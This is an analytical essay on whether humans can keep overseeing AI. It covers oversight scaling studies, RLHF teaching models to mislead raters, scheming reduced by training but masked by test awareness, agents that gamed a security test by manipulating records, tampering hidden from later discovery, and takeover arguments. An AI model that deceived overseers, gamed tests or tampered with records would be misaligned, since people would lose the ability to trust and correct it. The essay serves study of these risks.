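Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes with the gap in capability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had AI models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to catch or see through the other. In one game, a model hides a flaw in a program and another tries to find it. They estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Elo points more capable than the original overseer. In chess, a player rated that far below an opponent would expect to score about 9% of the available points.

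| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding the liar in a group) | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which each model supervises a somewhat stronger one. They fall further when the gap in ability between overseer and system is larger. Debate did best, perhaps because the judge could compare two opposing arguments. All the players were AI models in short games, so the percentages are not forecasts for people supervising real work. The stronger side was also trying to win, and an equally able system that was honest and explained its work would be much easier to oversee.

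People could also use other AI systems as checkers, as they used Lean's programs. But Lean's checkers follow fixed rules, while language models learn from much of the same text. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. If this continues, a second model will become less useful for catching the first one's errors, even though both make fewer.

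The studies give better evidence that people can supervise somewhat stronger systems than that they can supervise much stronger ones. The successes mostly come from cases where somebody could reduce a hard judgment to an easier one, such as whether a quotation is genuine or whether a particular line of code has a bug. There is little direct evidence on work that nobody knows how to break down this way, because researchers would have no answers to mark it against.

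### When the errors depend on who is checking

A calculator makes the same errors whoever is using it. Even when LaCour and colleagues altered a calculator to add 15% to answers, the errors were not concentrated where students were least likely to look. But developers often train AI models on people's approval, so the errors those people can't detect affect what the models learn.

An invented example shows how this can happen without an intention to deceive. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and a reviewer catches 15 of those. Training then removes every kind of answer that the reviewer rejected. Of the 85 that remain, only 5 are wrong, so the model is now right 94% of the time instead of 80%. But the reviewer, who used to catch three-quarters of the errors, now catches none and is useless as a check on the model.

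Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training models on people's ratings, can make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. Participants had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. They approved more answers after the model was trained this way, although the answers were no more likely to be right. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and about 18 on programming problems. Some of the trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried.

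The user of an agent often has only the agent's report of what it did. After a day's work on a program, an agent may report that all the tests passed. The user can run the tests again, but the agent may have taken thousands of steps, and checking them all could take longer than doing the work. If the report is false, the user may be worse off than without the tool, since they will build on work that doesn't exist. The gain therefore depends on the agent's honesty as well as its ability.

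In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A more capable model therefore does not necessarily give more reliable reports.

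One reply is that developers can measure such failures and reduce them through training, as engineers do with other faults. OpenAI's tests did find the problem, and the company did not release the model. There is also experimental evidence that training can reduce such failures. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, taught OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a written set of rules against covert actions, such as withholding information from its users or sabotaging a task. Across 26 kinds of test, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

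That is a large improvement, and people can benefit from a tool that isn't perfectly honest. However, the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, and Schoen and colleagues found that this recognition made covert actions less common. Some of the fall may therefore occur only in tests. Developers can reduce this problem by making tests more realistic, but they need to know the truth to mark them, so the tests tend to cover work that somebody can check.

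If someone checked 300 randomly chosen answers from a calculator and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that it was wrong less than 1% of the time, including on the sums they hadn't checked. The same 300 checks on an agent's reports would support that conclusion only if the agent could not tell which reports people were able to check.

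## The argument that people with AI tools will keep pace with AI

If people can use the same AI that an AI agent runs on, the agent may never get far ahead of them. Several writers have used this idea to argue that a loss of control is less likely than many fear. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Tools have always raised human performance.
2. People will have a tool version of whatever AI can do.
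3. So AI agents will have no overwhelming advantage over people with tools.
4. So people are less likely to lose control to AI, or will lose it more slowly.

Tools raise performance on average, though dictionaries often made no difference and a spelling checker made good writers worse. In many of the experiments, people, including doctors and novices, used the same AI models that researchers also tested alone. Going by the averages in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, access to an AI that outperformed people closed only a little more than half of the gap between them. The AI's remaining advantage is not overwhelming, but the figure comes mostly from short tasks and AI systems that are now more than three years old. None of the experiments tested the conclusion about control.

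### Two versions from 2022

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that "human level" keeps rising because people's tools keep improving. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) In her example, an AI agent that made art would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. She argues that if the gap between AI and people with tools is smaller, AI will gain power more slowly and people can more easily prevent it from taking over, for example by subsidising work that involves humans. She doesn't claim that people will outdo AI.

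She lists three advantages that an agent may still have over a person with a tool:

- There may be no equivalent tool, if every way of training a sufficiently capable AI turns it into an agent.
- An agent can choose every step with the final goal in mind. A tool that looks for the cheapest steel for a bridge won't notice that a wooden bridge would do.
- People use their own minds more smoothly than they use a tool. Someone who is quick at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but has no such edge in choosing a mortgage, because anyone will take out a calculator for that.

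Grace therefore expects the smoother interface to matter most in brief, fast and unimportant tasks. But her list leaves out the disadvantage that people often reject a better tool's right answers. This showed up repeatedly in the experiments and workplace studies, even in decisions as important as bail.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other uses AI for every role. They accept that AI will surpass people in engineering and many other fields, but both firms would benefit from that. The second firm's only advantage would be its AI chief executive, and they expect this advantage to be small.

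If an AI adviser suggests selling a product at a loss to win market share, a human chief executive can understand and assess the idea. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that nobody can briefly explain, like a chess program that gives up its queen because of what happens in thousands of possible continuations. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies work well in an unpredictable world, or that a company's board would trust one blindly. Nobody has run this contest. It would be a good test of complementarity because the two firms differ only in who makes the final decisions.

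### How much room there is above human level

AI can pull far ahead of people only at tasks where much better performance is possible. Grace calls this room for improvement "headroom". No machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, and even a genius could hardly improve on the fork. She sees more headroom in contests, where any edge over an opponent counts, and in work that goes faster when someone thinks faster. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall but considers the question open.

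Barak and Edelman think there is little room to improve on humans at long-term strategy, and compare it to weather forecasting. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 100%. A forecast that starts with a 1% error will be of some use for about 13 days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend this to only about 33 days. If business and politics work like this, a vastly more intelligent planner would not see much further ahead than a human one.

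Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, objected that wealth and technology, unlike the weather, have kept growing instead of varying around a fixed average. One of the essay's two writers answered that such trends are the predictable part of the future, and simple rules can forecast them about as well as complicated ones. But a firm doesn't have to forecast the economy to profit from inventing a better battery. Planners can also change their plans. A captain who can't predict next month's storms can still cross an ocean by correcting course every day. Similarly, an AI that notices changes sooner and replans faster could have a large advantage without seeing far ahead.

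Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests as evidence that intelligence matters less for strategy. The chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with about 1.2 for doctors. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%.

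Several commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, thought this inference was weak. Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on four unrelated qualities, one of which is intelligence, and companies choose people three standard deviations above average on the four combined. These people will typically be only 1.5 standard deviations above average in intelligence, although more intelligence would help any of them. The Swedish scores also cover only the human range, so they are little evidence about a planner far outside it.

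AI might not need better long-term strategy to take control. One commenter suggested that it could make short, simple plans in fields where it does have an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks.

Nate Soares, who later co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, replied to Grace's post in a few lines. On headroom, he wrote that ribosomes, which build proteins in cells from genetic instructions, show "cognition-bound superpowers exist". He presumably meant that extremely powerful technology is physically possible, and that people lack it mainly because they haven't worked out how to design it. This is a good reason to expect a lot of headroom in some fields, but it doesn't settle whether an AI agent would develop such technology well before people using AI.

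In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) think many of Grace's points apply to AI that is slightly more capable than a person, but that companies will keep building more capable systems until some could overpower humanity. Competition helps drive this. If one party uses AI to place election advertisements, its rival will want an AI that can beat it. They also argue that it doesn't matter if most tasks leave little room to do better than people, as long as AI can become better at taking over than people are at stopping it.

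A reader objected that people's defences will improve too, partly because they can use AI to keep other AI in check. One of the pair admitted that their response had not dealt with this well, but expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to control it. The argument therefore depends heavily on how far AI can help people supervise AI, and the oversight experiments suggest that this help becomes less reliable as the gap in ability grows.

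### Whether a useful tool stays a tool

Both versions of the argument assume that people can have AI's abilities without AI pursuing goals of its own. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. A tool and an agent would both calculate which action best achieves some aim, but the tool would show that action to a person, while the agent would take it. Developers could therefore get the benefit of an agent's intelligence by changing only the last step.

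The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that limiting AI to giving advice would lose more capability than it seems. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so it can do at least as well as a tool, and it may do better when acting helps. Acting can help even with purely intellectual work. For example, researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in and stop when the answer is clear may need far fewer patients than those who fix the number in advance. An AI that chooses what to read, how long to think and which experiment to run next has similar advantages over one that only answers the question it receives.

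A tool's advice may also lead its user to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical user who asks an AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. These include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI do the work.

Barak and Edelman's argument allows for AI that acts on its own. Their "short-term AI" includes systems that drive cars or trade shares, as long as the systems' goals do not extend far into the future. Their example is an AI that writes programs and also writes the tests for its later work. It could write a faulty test now, accept a low score for it, and get high scores on its later work. They think it would have no reason to do this, because its training rewarded each task separately.

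The most detailed reply on LessWrong described how this kind of training could still produce longer-term goals. Suppose a company rewards an AI for code that seems to work well during its first hour of use. This encourages the AI to write good code, but also to tamper with the records or forge user reports. If the company discovers the tampering weeks later, it can train the AI to stop. The AI may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways nobody will discover later, which requires it to plan further ahead. The commenter guessed a 40% chance that tampering would become a serious problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods.

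According to a reply defending the essay, a company would suffer much of the harm if an AI deceived it, so it would take precautions, as it does against dishonest employees or sloppy accounting, whereas a company that emits carbon dioxide leaves most of the damage to others. This is a reasonable answer if the tampering eventually hurts the company, but a weaker one if the tampering is never discovered or the company discovers it too late to act.

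Paul Christiano, who earlier studied debate with Beth Barnes, described an example of such behaviour in a lecture in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said AI agents had cheated to get a good score in a computer security test, partly by manipulating records. People found out, so the case also shows that tampering can fail.

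*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Soares's book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that AI companies are deliberately building agents, rather than trying to keep AI as a tool, because their users want them. Someone who uses AI to keep pace with AI is therefore increasingly in charge of agents, which can work only if the agents do what that person wants. The LessWrong commenter who described tampering also warned that if many AI systems have bad goals, the ones people rely on for protection may join the others.

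### What it costs to keep a person involved

The person in a human-tool system takes time, and the delay matters more as AI gets faster. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule about how far one can speed up a process by improving part of it. If AI does a share p of the work, measured by time, and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI speeds up only the part of a task that takes a fraction p of the total time, the whole task can't speed up by a factor of more than 1/(1 − p), however fast the AI becomes. For example, if a person accounts for half of the time a trading program takes to make a decision, a better program can at most double the speed of the decision.

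The table follows an invented job in which a person spends one hour directing and checking an AI's work.

| Time the AI works | Total time with the person | How many times as fast the AI would be alone |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 10 hours | 1.1 |
| 54 minutes | 1 hour 54 minutes | 2.1 |
| 5.4 minutes | About 1 hour 5 minutes | 12 |

The person's hour is a small part of the time spent on the first job and nearly all of the time spent on the last. The person's share of the cost grows in the same way if the AI becomes cheaper while wages stay the same. The hour may still be worthwhile if the person catches a mistake that would have ruined the job, so its value depends on how often the person catches such mistakes and how much damage they would have done.

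Grace's point about mortgages applies here too. If a person spends an hour choosing the site for a power station, that adds little time to a project that takes years. But many large projects consist of thousands of small decisions. A company can have people approve its AI's main plan without losing much time. If they also approve every purchase and code change, a competitor whose AI works alone may get far ahead.

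Gwern thinks markets and armies will keep replacing people with AI, although laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow this down. Companies may choose an AI that is worse than a person in many ways if it is much faster or cheaper. People can therefore lose their roles before AI does the whole job better, even if their skills complement the AI's.

Grace mentions that uncertainty about an AI's goals gives employers a reason to choose people instead. If an agent is only slightly better than a person with a less independent tool, employers may prefer the person wherever trust matters. But they give up more by choosing the person as the agent's advantage grows. Governments could require human approval for certain decisions so that careful companies don't lose business to careless ones. They would also have to make sure the person approving each decision has enough time and information to say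 no.

### Tools all the way down

Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, rejects the division between people and their tools that the argument has assumed so far. He regards mental abilities as tools too, so the ability to achieve goals comes from "tools all the way down", including hands, language, a brain that can learn from others, and everything people have built. He thinks it is a mistake to single out intelligence as the one tool that will control all the others. He doubts, for example, that John von Neumann, a mathematical genius, would have been good at taking over the world.

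Vinding also gives reasons to doubt that technological progress makes a quick AI takeover more likely. In a more advanced society, an AI's opponents would be more capable, the AI would have more technology to master, and people might know more about the dangers. These are good reasons not to assume that a highly intelligent AI would face people with only today's technology. But they are weaker if AI systems operate most of the advanced technology, because an AI trying to take control would then already know how to use it.

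If the brain is one tool among many, people may also replace it like any other tool. In *Intelligence Augmentation*, Tyler agrees that computers have made people far more capable, but he expects machines to take over the brain's functions one by one until the brain is redundant. He sees augmentation mostly as a way to get from existing human brains to pure machine intelligence.

Tyler's reasons are mainly practical. Partnerships between people and machines have a head start because they begin with a human brain, so they are useful from the first day and pay for their own improvement. A project to build a machine that works alone must spend a lot before it can compete. But people take in and give out information slowly, especially through a keyboard, so they become the bottleneck as the machines improve. Tyler therefore accepts that tools help people but does not expect people to have a lasting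 role.

In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, he predicts that people's role in the work will shrink gradually, as they come to trust the code that machines write and review it less and less often. The rapid growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's research fits that direction but looks less gradual than he predicted.

Vinding and Tyler can both be right if people and machines improve together for a long time while the human contribution slowly shrinks. In a later post, *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding points out that such a future need not arrive soon or suddenly. But a slow change protects people only if they use the time to secure their position, for example by keeping legal control of AI systems and the ability to shut them down.

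### What has happened since 2022

Several of the expectations about AI's limits are now old enough to compare with events. Some of Grace's expectations describe what the world might look like if her counterarguments were right, so they are not firm predictions.

| Expectation in 2022 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning struggles with long, open-ended tasks (Barak and Edelman) | Mostly overtaken |
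| Greater intelligence adds little to persuasion (Barak and Edelman) | Some evidence against |
| AI helps people to prove that software is secure (Barak and Edelman) | More plausible, since AI can write very long machine-checked proofs |
| AI can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can (Grace) | Has held up so far |
| Demand is mostly for AI that answers, not AI that acts (Grace) | Wrong |
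| People do most advanced science with AI as a tool (Grace) | Partly right: people still lead most of it, but often with agents |
| An AI chief executive has little advantage over a human one with AI staff (Barak and Edelman) | Untested |

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by rewarding good results. Barak and Edelman thought this would work poorly for long tasks because an AI that hits a dead end never reaches the reward. If an AI has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it will complete 37% of 100-step tasks but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks, so it will get almost no useful feedback on the longer ones. This reasoning is correct, but the failure rate can fall. At 0.1% a step, the AI will complete 37% of the 1,000-step tasks.

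Progress on longer tasks has been fast. In his November lectures, Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety test of freelance jobs that take about 10 hours. Infobae reports that AI did less than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and about 40% by the time he spoke. But a client can judge a freelance job when it is finished, so these are still short-term tasks in Barak and Edelman's sense. The results contradict their doubts about the training method but do not test their main claim about strategy.

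They also doubted that intelligence would help AI manipulate people, since even a clever adult has trouble talking a child out of a toy. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is some evidence against this, because training a model on people's approval made it better at getting them to accept wrong answers. But persuading someone that a program works is easier than persuading them to hand over power.

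### The dispute in late 2026

Christiano, now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in the same lectures that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). By a takeover he means AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens in the world. Trying to stop them would then be as futile as one person trying to stop the US army.

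He called any figure a subjective opinion. In September, according to Infobae, he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%, so a "high" risk need not be a likely one. He thought the chance would be close to 50% if companies developed AI as fast as they could, which he does not expect. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that he worries about training that rewards models for high scores instead of real help, because models are learning to game the grading.

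Christiano expects people to have powerful AI tools without understanding what the tools are doing. According to BetaKit, he predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review other AI. He also said that not using such systems would be risky when other companies and countries use them. If he is right, people could have tools that can do everything AI can do and still lose control, because competition would push them to use tools they could not check.

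Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published a different view the same month in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones, similar to the distinction Barak and Edelman drew in 2022.

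Their case for human control doesn't require people with tools to match AI at every task. It depends more on institutions, and they urge governments and other organisations to reform and to make society more resilient to AI's risks. This position is stronger than the claim that people will keep pace, because laws and owners can limit what a more capable system does. But slow organisations would not help much if the loss of control began inside an AI company, which changes quickly and where agents already write most of the code. Organisations that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to adopt defences against it.
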